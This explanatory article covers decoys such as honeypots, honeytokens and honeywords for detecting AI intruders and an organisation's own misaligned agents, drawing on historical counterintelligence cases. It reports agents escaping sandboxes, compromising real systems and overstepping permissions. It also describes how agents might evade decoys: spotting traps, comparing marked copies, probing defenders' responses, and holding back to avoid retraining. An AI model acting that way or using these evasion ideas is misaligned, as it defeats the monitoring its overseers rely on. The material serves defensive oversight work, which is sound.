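# Decoys for detecting AI intruders and misaligned AI agents

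## What a decoy is and why touching one counts as evidence

In computer security, a decoy is a fake credential, file, service or document that an organisation plants where nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. Contact with it therefore suggests that an outsider has broken in or that somebody inside is looking where they should not. Defenders have set decoys for human hackers since the 1980s. AI systems now carry out parts of cyberattacks and sometimes go beyond the tasks their operators give them, so security companies and AI developers have begun to design decoys based on how these systems tend to behave.

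A honeypot is a decoy system or service with no production use, such as a fake file server that logs every connection. A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake cloud access key, placed in a configuration file, that raises an alert when someone tries to log in with it. An intruder takes the bait when it reads, uses or attacks a decoy in a way the decoy's designer can detect.

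Researchers who test AI models for misbehaviour use the word "honeypot" more loosely. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, a system that generates such tests, treats a honeypot as any realistic opportunity to pursue a misaligned goal. A chance to weaken a monitoring script during a routine code clean-up would qualify, even without a fake password or server. The two senses overlap when the opportunity is a planted asset.

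### Origins

The security researcher Lance Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defined a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". Spitzner credited the idea to Clifford Stoll, who planted files for a hacker in the 1980s, and to Bill Cheswick's paper "An Evening with Berferd". A honeypot should see no legitimate traffic, so it might produce 10 alerts a day where other tools produce 10,000. The word "honeytoken" came from Augusto Paes de Barros, who suggested on a mailing list in February 2003 that accounts and documents could serve as decoys, as machines already did. Spitzner replied with a design in which a document titled "payroll" contains a unique tracking number and a network sensor looks for that number. That July, Symantec (2003) published a fuller account, using the example of a hospital that adds a record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy.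 No doctor or nurse needs the record, so an employee who opens it is probably looking through records without a work reason.

### Agents, and the two targets

Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, says that "AI agent" has no settled definition. It describes agents as AI systems that decide what actions to take and then take them, through tools, on a user's behalf. A coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the relevant files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is an agent. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and the control loop. A typical harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output as text. The agent learns about a network, including any decoys on it, only through this output.

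The same channel makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows new instructions. For example, a hidden line in a web page might tell a shopping agent to send the user's address to a stranger. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that defenders may never fully fix the problem. Attackers can use this weakness to hijack an innocent agent, and defenders can use it by putting text in a decoy for a hostile agent to read.

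Decoys can target two kinds of AI agent. The first is the AI intruder, an agent that attacks a system from outside, whoever launched it. In a report on detecting offensive AI agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a September 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the coding agent Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Agents did roughly 80 to 90% of the work.

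The other target is an organisation's own agent when it becomes misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or uses means its developer or user did not intend. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without e-mail access that relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody has attacked this agent, and it has not malfunctioned. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) presents honeytokens as a way to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them.

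Decoy design depends on whether the target is an outside intruder or an internal agent. An outside intruder has no legitimate reason to be in the network, so everything it does there is trespass, but the defender knows little about its model, harness or instructions. An internal agent has valid credentials and a real task, and its operator can read the instructions and logs and compare any contact with a decoy against the task. The decoy has to be somewhere the agent doesn't need to go to do its task honestly, and some misbehaviour will never involve a decoy. Anthropic describes an agent, barred from the personnel system, that works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it has permission to read, which a fake password elsewhere on the network would not reveal.

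An AI agent that strays from one organisation's control can become an intruder in another's systems. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) describes how an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had left a test environment and compromised the real systems of three organisations. Those organisations would have needed decoys to detect outsiders, while Anthropic would have needed decoys to detect misbehaviour by its own agents.

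### Three conditions

A decoy yields useful evidence only if the target comes across it and touches it, and legitimate users leave it alone. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues broke these requirements into measurable properties for decoys aimed at human insiders.

Whether an attacker meets a decoy depends on where it is placed. A decoy outside the attacker's route detects nothing, however well made it is. Bowen and colleagues count the actions a user must perform before a document comes into view, which is zero for a file on the desktop and higher for one deep in a directory.

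Whether a target takes a decoy depends on what the target wants and whether it believes the decoy is real. The decoy maker Thinkst emphasises the target's goals, arguing in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that an attacker who wants cloud access cannot resist a cloud key, and that agents also pursue their objectives doggedly. Bowen and colleagues propose testing believability by showing an adversary one real document and one decoy and asking it to pick the real one. If the decoy is perfect, the adversary picks correctly half the time. Many decoys are much less convincing. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, gives the example of cloud keys that a tool fills in from a template, with a default region and a generic username. Their format is valid, but a skilled attacker who has studied the organisation will recognise them as decoys. Believability matters less when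 opening a decoy file is enough to set off the alarm, because the attacker has to open the file to judge it.

The requirement that legitimate users stay away is in tension with the other two. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a more enticing or believable decoy is also more likely to confuse the people who work near it. Ideally, they want the owner to recognize the decoy easily while a thief mistakes it for the real thing, but they left the problem open for the most privileged and sophisticated insiders.

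In their own trial, they put login details for rigged machines on web forums and chat channels, and 20 visitors arrived in the first week. In almost all cases the decoys were among the first files the visitors viewed, but only five visitors set off the alarm, which responded to misuse of the fake credentials inside. An unknown share of the 20 were merely curious, so the trial cannot give a catch rate for thieves. Still, an alarm triggered by reading a decoy would have picked out a very different group from one triggered by logging in with its credentials.

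### What an alert is worth

Suppose a company's systems handle 100,000 sessions, 10 of them hostile, and a decoy catches 9 of the 10. Of the 99,990 legitimate sessions, 0.01% also touch the decoy, because somebody opened the wrong folder or a program scanned a whole directory. That produces about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones, so about 47% of alerts are real. If 1% of legitimate sessions touch the decoy instead, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of alerts are real.

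Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general form:

odds that an alert is real = odds that any session is hostile × (share of hostile sessions that touch the decoy ÷ share of legitimate sessions that touch it)

The starting odds that a session is hostile are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. In the 0.01% case, the ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000, which raises the odds to roughly 0.9 to 1. In the 1% case, the ratio is only 90. The table keeps the 10 hostile sessions and varies the two rates.

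| Hostile sessions that touch the decoy | Legitimate sessions that touch it | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.01% | about 10 | 47% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 1% | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.001% | about 1 | 75% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | about 90,000 | 0.01% |

Catching all ten intruders out of ten instead of nine barely changes the result. The decoy that misses seven intruders out of ten but almost never attracts an honest user gives the most trustworthy alerts of the five. In the last row, hostile and non-hostile agents touch the decoy at the same rate, so a session that triggers an alert is no more likely to be hostile than one picked at random.

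Decoys should therefore trigger on behavior that only hostile agents show. Agents of every kind list directories and read the files they find, so a decoy that triggers on reading provides weak evidence of hostility. Far fewer honest tasks require taking a password from an unrelated file and trying it on a server that the task never mentioned. A decoy that triggers on that step will miss some intruders, as the five alarms among 20 visitors suggest, but the table shows why accepting those misses can still be worthwhile.

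Stefan Axelsson made the underlying argument about intrusion detection in general in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Keeping the detection rate at 100% but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers the share to around 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms then.

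An asset with no legitimate use can still receive innocent visits, which the literature on decoys often overlooks. *PHANTOM* calls any interaction with a genuine decoy an "unambiguous policy violation", and Mittelsteadt and colleagues credit honeypots with near-zero false positives because they have no legitimate users. By contrast, a 2003 Symantec article warns that whoever opens a decoy document may be a thief or a confused employee, and that the defender needs other tools to find out which. Legitimate AI agents also touch decoys in some tests. Alerts become less reliable as attacks become rarer. Even for the decoy with a 0.01% false-positive rate, only about 8% of alerts would be real if one session in 100,000 were hostile instead of ten.

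### Honeywords

In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) designed a decoy that honest users almost never touch. Computer systems usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that nobody can simply read back. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Juels and Rivest proposed storing, say, 20 hashes for every user, one of the real password and 19 of fake passwords called honeywords. A separate, hardened server called the honeychecker stores only the position of each user's real password in the list. When somebody logs in, the main system hashes what they typed. If the result matches the seventh entry, for example, the system sends that position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the real password is at a different position.

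If the honeywords are as plausible as the real password, a thief who has cracked all 20 entries picks the real one only one time in 20, so at least 95% of such login attempts set off the alarm. Juels and Rivest argue that even a 25% chance per attempt could be enough to expose systematic use of a stolen file. At those odds, a thief who tried ten accounts would escape notice about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). The scheme meets all three conditions because the honeywords are in the file the thief stole, the thief has to choose among them blindly, and the real user need not know that they exist.

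### Why AI attackers reopen the design question

Honeywords work equally well against a person and a machine, because neither has the information needed to pick out the real password. Most other decoys depend on a less reliable basis, a guess about what an attacker will do next, and designers made those guesses about people and simple scripts. In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots that use language models to imitate real servers, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) sort attackers into scripted bots, AI agents and humans. They find such honeypots too elaborate and costly for bots and not convincing enough for skilled humans, and conclude that designers should aim at agents.

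Unlike scripts, AI agents read and reason about what they find. Thinkst observes that they pass output the defender controls directly into their decision-making, so a decoy can include a plain-language message to the intruder, which a script would ignore. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods, while bots follow rigid patterns. An agent that can plan an intrusion may also be able to recognize that a conveniently placed password is a trap. Companies also run their own agents on the same networks, sometimes built on the same models as the intruder, and their routine behavior may look much more like an intruder's than an office worker's does.

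According to the decoy company Tracebit (2026), the strongest models, once they have a foothold, can gain higher privileges and take data out within minutes. Tracebit adds that spotting an attack is not the same as stopping it. Human review is often slower. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. An automatic response removes the wait but makes false alarms more disruptive. With the decoy that 1% of legitimate sessions touch, cutting off every session at first contact would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate sessions to stop nine intruders.

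## Case reports of planted information in counterintelligence

Long before anyone left a fake password on a server, intelligence services planted false information to see where it would turn up. Accounts of these operations in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and misleading an opponent's spies, are detailed but weak evidence. Nobody ran a control group, the people giving the accounts usually took part in the operations, and memoirs rarely include lures that failed. The cases still matter to decoy designers because the operations relied on things the target did routinely, and someone then had to interpret the response.

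### The water shortage at Midway

In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers could read enough of Japan's main naval code to know that a large attack was coming in June on a place the Japanese called "AF". Analysts in the Philippines had identified AF as Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii, on 13 March, and units in Hawaii and Melbourne later reached the same answer. According to a Department of Defense account of the Battle of Midway, they reasoned partly from having seen designators beginning with A assigned to other places in the Hawaiian Islands. Staff in Washington were not convinced, and in the week after 15 May they took AF for Samoa, the US West Coast and even Hawaii, according to the historian Parker in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*.

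Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Pearl Harbor, knew about Midway's water supply from earlier work at the University of Hawaii. Holmes proposed sending Midway's commander an order over the undersea cable from Oahu, which Japan could not intercept. The order would tell the commander to radio a false report, in plain English, that the water plant had seriously broken down. A colleague, Joe Finnegan, predicted that the Japanese listening post on Wake Island would pick up the message and pass it to Tokyo. On 22 May the Melbourne unit circulated a decoded Japanese report that the "AF air unit" had only enough water for two weeks.

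The ruse relied on routine signals reporting, in which a listening post forwards what it hears and labels the sender with its own side's code. The Americans needed a Japanese clerk to write "AF" beside a message the Americans knew had come from Midway. This could happen even if Japan did not believe the shortage was real or act on it.

Melbourne noted on the intercept that it would confirm the identification "if authentic", and asked Hawaii to check. A Japanese officer who suspected a trick could have repeated the message under a false designator, or the listening post could have mistaken the sender. Both possibilities were unlikely, because three codebreaking units had already reached the same conclusion by other means. The ruse therefore only confirmed a strong guess, but that mattered because, as NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) puts it, Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit America's limited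 forces on a hunch.

Even this famous case is thinly documented. Parker searched the Pacific Fleet's message files and war diary for the order to Midway, and once wrote that no direct evidence of the episode existed. Donald Showers, a retired admiral who had sat at the desk next to Holmes, then wrote to say that he had witnessed the conversation. His account and Holmes's memoir differ on whose desk it took place at. Parker believes the intercept ended the argument over AF, but the surviving records contain no reply from the doubters in Washington.

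### Marked copies and barium meals

The Americans at Midway used planted information to learn what a label meant, but spy-catchers usually need to find the source of a leak. Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described the standard method in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987). MI5 called it a barium meal, after the chalky drink that makes a patient's gut show up on an X-ray. An officer might tell one suspected double agent, and nobody else, that a certain hiding place held important papers. If somebody then disturbed the hiding place, the officer would suspect that agent.

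When there are several suspects, the officer gives each a slightly different version of the information and waits to see which one surfaces. Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987) gave this variant its popular name, the canary trap. Clancy's hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of 96 numbered copies a different combination. He makes the paragraphs lurid so that a reporter will want to quote them word for word. He expects to identify the copy from two or three quoted paragraphs, but two would often be too few. Two paragraphs allow only 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, so some of the 96 copies must share one. Three paragraphs allow 216, enough to tell all the copies apart.

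A canary trap relies on spies passing on whatever looks valuable, or on journalists quoting striking phrases exactly. It points to the copy that leaked, but somebody still has to connect that copy to a person. In April 2026, Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) reported that another organisation, the Centurion Project, had used the Republican Party of Alberta's copy of the voter list without authorisation. A canary trap had pointed to that copy, but it could not show whether a party official had handed the list over or somebody had taken it.

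The British celebrity Coleen Rooney had the same problem in 2019. She posted invented stories on a private Instagram page, hid them from every follower except one account, and then saw them in *The Sun*. The account belonged to Rebekah Vardy, who denied leaking and sued for libel. The trap had identified only an account, which more than one person could use. After a trial, the judge concluded that Vardy's agent had probably passed stories to the newspaper with Vardy's knowledge.

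Marks also fail when recipients can get someone else's copy. After several leaks at Tesla in 2008, Elon Musk reportedly sent each employee a slightly different e-mail. The company's general counsel forwarded his own version to staff, which gave any leaker a copy that wouldn't identify them.

### The Double-Cross System

Unlike a barium meal, which is a single test, MI5's deception during the Second World War lasted for years. MI5 caught the spies whom the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent to Britain, and had many of them keep reporting under British control. The Twenty Committee, chaired by the Oxford historian John Masterman, decided what they could send. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Masterman wrote an internal history in 1945, which appeared in the United States in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System* after MI5 had tried to prevent its publication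 in Britain (The Spectator, 1986).

Most of what the double agents sent to the Abwehr was true. The Abwehr relied on their reports because it had few other ways of seeing inside Britain, and its officers' careers depended partly on the agents they ran. But an agent who sent only falsehoods or trivia would have lost their trust. Masterman's committee therefore had to persuade the armed services to release real facts year after year, in the hope of one large deception later. Allied commanders even let the agent Garbo, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, warn the Germans of the Normandy landings a few hours before the troops reached the beaches. They judged that the warning would come too late to help the defenders and would make his later reports more credible. The German radio operator in Madrid did not answer at the scheduled time, so the message went out even later.

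MI5 had several ways to check whether the Germans believed its agents' reports. The questions the Germans sent the agents showed what they wanted to know and, indirectly, what they thought they already knew. The Germans also kept paying the agents and awarded Garbo an Iron Cross, which suggested that they trusted them. The most useful check was the Abwehr's radio traffic. British codebreakers read much of it, which gave MI5 a better view of how its target handled planted information than most defenders have had. MI5 could often follow a false report from the German station that received it to Berlin.

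On 9 June 1944, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept large forces around Calais for weeks, but it is unclear how much the message contributed. German commanders already expected the main landing there because it was the shortest crossing, and the Allies were also using dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to suggest an army waiting in Kent. Intercepted German messages could show that a report had arrived and that somebody had taken it seriously, but not what the commanders would have done without it.

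### Fake defence files at Berkeley

The modern honeytoken developed from an operation by Clifford Stoll that was originally meant to keep an intruder busy. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes a break-in at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which did no classified research. Staff noticed the break-in in August 1986 because the accounts in an accounting program did not balance. They left the intruder's access open and recorded every keystroke on printers and separate computers. Over ten months, they watched the intruder try about 450 computers and enter more than 30. German telephone technicians could trace the connections to a city, but the connections were too short to trace to an individual telephone.

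Stoll's team knew from the printouts what the intruder wanted, because on each new machine the intruder searched the files for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme). The team therefore invented a set of memos about computing for SDI and added a mailing list and form letters that offered further documents by post from a fictitious secretary. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them, and an alarm reported anyone who did. These limits kept ordinary staff from opening the files by accident but did not stop the intruder, who had stolen a system manager's powers.

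The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States sent the invented secretary a letter asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information.

The letter is much harder to explain innocently than the hour of reading, because a bored student might also spend an hour on secret-looking memos about missile defence. The secretary existed only in the planted files, so somebody had passed the name from a computer session in Germany to a correspondent in America. Stoll concluded that this was attempted espionage and left that part of the investigation to the FBI. In 1990 a German court convicted the intruder, Markus Hess, of espionage for the Soviet Union.

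The team had been slow to accept that the intruder might be foreign. The intruder sometimes chose German passwords and used AT&T's version of Unix commands instead of Berkeley's, and network delays pointed overseas. Stoll admits these clues baffled the staff because they had assumed they were chasing a Berkeley student. The bait helped produce evidence that did not fit that assumption.

### Google's invented searches

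Google's 2010 sting targeted automated data collection. Search Engine Land's *Google*, which broke the story in February 2011, traces the suspicion to May 2010, when Google's engineers noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was unusually good at rare misspellings. When somebody typed "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia article first. Bing listed the same article first without correcting the spelling. That October, Google also saw the two engines' top ten results overlap much more often.

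Google made up about 100 search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", that returned nothing or a few poor matches on both Google and Bing. It then wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each term. Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the terms from laptops at home and clicked the planted results, using Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing Toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature turned on. By 31 December, Bing was showing the planted pages for 7 to 9 of the terms, depending on when Google checked. At a conference that eWeek covered, the Google engineer Matt Cutts compared the method to a map maker drawing a fake street to see who copies it.

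More than 90 of the 100 baits failed, but the few that worked were strong evidence that data had passed from one company to the other. The planted pages had nothing to do with the terms, so the matches were very unlikely to be coincidental. Even if each term independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by accident, the chance of seven or more matches in 100 would be roughly 1 in 70 billion.

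The explanation for the match was less clear. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi denied copying any competitor's results and called the sting a "honeypot" attack similar to click fraud, in which spammers generate fake clicks. He confirmed that Bing learned from records of what its users clicked across the web, but said this was one of more than a thousand inputs. Search Engine Land's *Bing*, a follow-up based on interviews with Microsoft staff, reports that Bing observed searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and treated the page a user visited next as a possible answer. On this account, Bing used a general search signal and had none specific to Google. Bing's staff added that most of the baits failed because the ranking software's confidence in that signal was often too low, even when no other signal was available. They attributed October's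 increase in overlap to a new ranking algorithm.

In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts replied that a paper by Microsoft researchers on spelling correction described working out how search engines encode an accepted spelling suggestion in a web address. One of its figures appeared to use Google's format. Cutts saw this as at least one case in which Microsoft had deliberately mined Google. He also defended the nonsense terms as the easiest way to test a practice that Google believed affected many searches.

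A commenter on that post proposed the control that Google had left out. Google could have put invented words on pages of unrelated websites, linked those pages to other sites, clicked the links with the same browser settings and checked whether Bing learned those associations too. A positive result would have supported Microsoft's account that Bing learned from clicks on websites in general. Without the control, the sting showed that clicks on Google's results could affect Bing's rankings, but not whether Microsoft had singled Google out or how much ordinary searches changed. The Noisy Channel's *Google vs Bing a Tweetle Beetle Battle Muddle* (2011) observed that the two companies largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the practice was wrong, which planted pages could not settle.

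### Angleton and the cost of false suspicion

Inside a secret service, a mistaken reading of evidence can go unchallenged for years. James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the Soviet KGB, defected, told the agency that it had a Soviet mole, and warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's story. Angleton and others treated the contradiction as a sign that Nosenko was one of the false defectors. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years and later accepted him as genuine.

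Angleton's hunt put dozens of CIA officers under suspicion but found no mole among them. It ended or stalled several careers and made the agency wary of recruiting Soviet sources. In 1980 Congress authorised compensation for officers the hunt had harmed. Years before the hunt began, Angleton had confided in Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was a Soviet agent.

Wright's search in Britain went much the same way. According to Anderson in the *Literary Review*, Wright chaired a joint committee of MI5 and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that looked for Soviet infiltrators, and investigated MI5's director general, Roger Hollis. The inquiry ended without a conclusion in 1971, and MI5's official historian has since dismissed it as misconceived. The author Tim Tate told SpyCast (2024) that detecting spies from such fragments is like a Rorschach test, in which people see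 different things in the same ink blot.

Both hunts relied heavily on evidence that fitted guilt and innocence about equally well. If a true defector and a false one would both contradict Golitsyn, the contradiction doesn't help tell them apart. An investigator who believes in a master plot can even count a lack of evidence as proof of the plotters' skill. A barium meal is open to the same abuse. If the planted story never surfaces, an investigator already sure of the suspect's guilt may decide that the suspect saw through it. The test protects against this only if the investigator decides beforehand what result would count in the suspect's favour.

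### Habits that many copies share

Wright, Masterman and Stoll all dealt with people. Pappa and Roberts (2026) apply this tradition to AI agents in *HoneyContent*, a position paper in which they design deceptions for companies. They start from the deception theorist Barton Whaley's view that every deception both hides something real and shows something false. The paper rests on theory, other people's experiments and an industry example they call anecdotal. The rest of the comparison between spies and agents is inference from the cases.

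The most directly transferable lesson is to base the lure on something the target routinely collects. Stoll used the intruder's search words, the Americans used Japan's reporting routine, and Google used a stream of browsing data. AI agents also have routines. Pappa and Roberts cite experiments in which language-model agents worked through a network step by step, following each lead until they had exhausted it, and infer that a planted trail could lead such an agent away from real assets. The Google case only partly supports this idea, because ranking software processes whatever it receives, while an agent can question why anyone would search for "hiybbprqag". However, experiments have found that a model may call something a trap and attack it anyway.

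An organisation's own agents may share these habits, so the lure also needs something to keep legitimate activity from triggering it. Google chose search terms that no ordinary user would type, and Stoll used file permissions.

Human spies differ from one another, but thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model, so a decoy that catches or misses one copy is likely to do the same with the others. Suppose a decoy has a 50% chance of catching any given intruder, and 20 intruders arrive. The chance that all 20 avoid it is about one in a million if they behave independently, but one in two if they are copies that always react identically. Real agents fall between these extremes because models choose their words partly at random and their instructions differ. The defender can reduce the risk by planting several decoys that depend on different habits, so that an agent that avoids one may still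 fall for another.

Masterman could not test a false report on copies of an Abwehr officer before sending it, but a company can run copies of its own agent through an ordinary task thousands of times with the decoy in place. If *n* independent rehearsals of honest work produce no contact with the decoy, the true rate of contact is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that honest sessions touch a decoy less than 0.01% of the time, the company would need about 30,000 rehearsals without contact, which is feasible with agents but not with employees. The result applies to real work only if the rehearsed tasks resemble it.

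Rehearsing on a stand-in is less reliable for an outside intruder, because the defender may guess the wrong model or lack the attacker's instructions and harness. A small change in any of these could alter what the agent looks for. The defender also hasn't watched the actual intruder, as Stoll did for months before he wrote any bait.

### Magruder's principle

The Calais deception reinforced a belief that German commanders already held. Deception planners call this approach Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to replace it with a new one. *Deception Maxims*, a CIA study from around 1980, lists it first among its rules. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War, who marched a small force back and forth in view of a much larger Union army at Yorktown in 1862. The Union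 commander, George McClellan, already tended to overestimate enemy numbers, and he began a siege.

Pappa and Roberts recommend a similar approach for AI intruders, without naming Magruder. A company that has announced an expansion of its cloud services might invent private network addresses for newly hired engineers. An attacker who searches the web finds the true announcement, and the false addresses fit it. They propose the same approach for an executive's account, with fake folders named after organisations the executive is publicly known to work with. They expect people and agents to find the decoys more plausible when the background is real and easy to check.

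Agents have expectations about what networks, configuration files and office documents look like, because their training included many descriptions of them. A decoy that matches the usual pattern should look normal to an agent, but how much this helps is uncertain. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the experiments that Pappa and Roberts cite, told them that agents are generally poor at judging whether content is authentic and depend heavily on how it is presented. He also said that many become "cautious" once they detect an attempt to manipulate them. If agents rely so heavily on presentation, an elaborate backstory may add little, and defenders would do better to focus on avoiding anything that looks like manipulation.

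Magruder's principle could also work against the defender. Some models readily suspect they are being tested, and a password lying in an obvious place fits that suspicion. An agent that already believes its surroundings are artificial may interpret each further decoy as confirmation, just as McClellan mistook each passing column for more troops. It might then avoid the decoy, or take it because it assumes that nothing in a test has real consequences. Taking it would set off the alarm but would provide less evidence of how the agent behaves when it thinks the stakes are real.

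### Marks, feedback and secrecy

Unique marks are easier to use with machines than with people. Software can generate a different fake key for every agent, session or folder, so an alert shows at once where the key came from. The key identifies the session that received it, as the voter list identified a party, but not who was responsible for its misuse. The agent may have passed the key to another agent through shared notes, or an outsider may have hijacked the agent with prompt injection. The operator needs the logs to find out how the key travelled.

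Clancy's distinctive phrases would probably work badly as marks against AI agents, because language models readily paraphrase, and an agent that summarises a stolen report may erase every marked phrase. A fake password or account number survives because the thief must copy it exactly to use it. Agents that work as a team could also compare their copies of a document and find the differences in seconds. They would then have a version they could leak without being identified, as Tesla's staff did by accident. A mark is safer in an item that only one agent receives, because there is no second copy to compare.

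In every successful case, the planner could find out what had happened to the bait. MI5 read decoded radio traffic, and Stoll used a bank of printers that the intruder could not detect even with a system manager's powers. An operator who runs its own agents can see more than either, since it can read every command and often the model's written reasoning. It should keep those records where the agent cannot read or alter them. Against an outside agent, the defender sees little beyond the agent's contact with the decoy. An untouched decoy may be badly placed or unattractive, or the intruder may have recognised it. Google never learned for certain why more than 90 of its baits failed.

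Records also offer some protection against Angleton's mistake. An operator that suspects an agent can restore the same files and instructions, run the session fifty times and see how often the task leads to the decoy without any bad intent, whereas nobody could rerun Nosenko's defection. But a false alarm about an agent could halt a large amount of useful work, because a company that decides one copy is untrustworthy has reason to distrust every copy of that model.

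Secrecy matters for AI decoys too, but some lures need less of it than others. The Midway operation depended on hiding that the Americans could read the Japanese code, which is why the order went by cable. After the battle, the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story implying that the Navy had known Japan's plan in advance. The government sought charges against the newspaper, but the case collapsed because the Navy would not give a grand jury the secret evidence it needed. Marked copies can still work after the technique becomes public, because a thief who knows that lists contain marks still has to find the ones in a particular copy. Wright's memoir revealed the barium meal in 1987, and Alberta still traced a voter list with marked copies in 2026.

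A defender against AI agents can therefore reveal that it uses decoys, but should not reuse the same ones. If a decoy's wording or layout becomes public, it may enter the training data of later models, and every copy of those models could then recognise the decoy. Such knowledge spreads less evenly among people, and a new recruit may never hear of it. When one copy of a model already in use discovers a decoy, the other copies do not learn of it unless someone passes the discovery on, for example through shared memory or new instructions. The decoy may therefore keep working against other copies for some time, though an attacker who runs many copies could shorten that time.

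The defender's own reaction can give a decoy away. An attacker with a hundred agents could have each try a different password and note which agents lose their connection. Stoll's team faced a similar problem and planned to disguise their response. When the intruder seemed about to download sensitive files, they could add noise to the line that looked like an ordinary network fault. A defender could similarly disguise a response to an AI agent as slow replies or routine error messages. Masterman and Stoll also had time to wait and watch, but an agent that can take data out within minutes leaves the defender much less time to watch in secret before acting.

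## Theory of when an agent takes bait

An agent that finds a password in a stray configuration file can use it or leave it alone. If the password is real, using it brings the agent a benefit *V*. If it is a decoy, using it sets off an alarm and costs the agent *C*. An agent that thinks the password is a decoy with probability *p* therefore expects to gain (1 − *p*)*V* and to lose *pC*. Leaving the password alone brings nothing, so using it pays when

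(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*, which is the same as *p* < *V*/(*V* + *C*).

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) derives the same threshold for an attacker deciding whether to attack a machine that might be a honeypot. The threshold depends on the size of *C* relative to *V*. The table sets *V* at 10.

| Cost of detection (*C*) | The agent takes the bait if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
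| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

An agent with little to lose should use a password even if it is 90% sure the password is a trap. If the agent has more to lose, with *C* at 90, it should stay away even if it sees only an 11% chance of a trap.

An agent often has other options. If the best of them is worth *W*, the threshold falls to (*V* − *W*)/(*V* + *C*). With *V* = 10, *C* = 1 and *W* = 8, it falls from 91% to 18%, so an agent with little to lose may still skip a suspicious password because a safer route is nearly as good.

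Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, work through a similar choice for a hacker who can always move to another computer. Moving takes 31 minutes, one to inspect the new machine and 30 to break in. The hacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the current machine is a honeypot, and values a honeypot a fifth as much as a real machine. Under these assumptions, the hacker should leave if more than about 18 minutes of work remain and stay otherwise. Clues that appear early therefore drive away more attackers than clues that appear late. An AI agent whose instructions name a single target has no other machine to move to, which should make it harder to deter.

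### Agents with and without a stake

A language model isn't harmed merely because a honeypot logs its commands. The person who launched an AI intruder may lose a foothold in the network or expose an attack method, but the agent takes those losses into account only if its instructions or training lead it to. An intruder told to collect credentials but not to stay hidden may behave as though *C* were close to zero. Its threshold is then near 100%, so it can reasonably attack something even after calling it a trap. The same applies to a company's own agent that oversteps to finish its job, for instance by using a password from another team's folder, which it may not think of as a risk.

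A misaligned agent risks more by taking bait if its aims reach beyond the current session. If an alarm leads the developer to retrain the model or withdraw every copy, the agent loses its chance to achieve those aims. Decoys should therefore catch careless overreach more easily than patient, deliberate misbehaviour.

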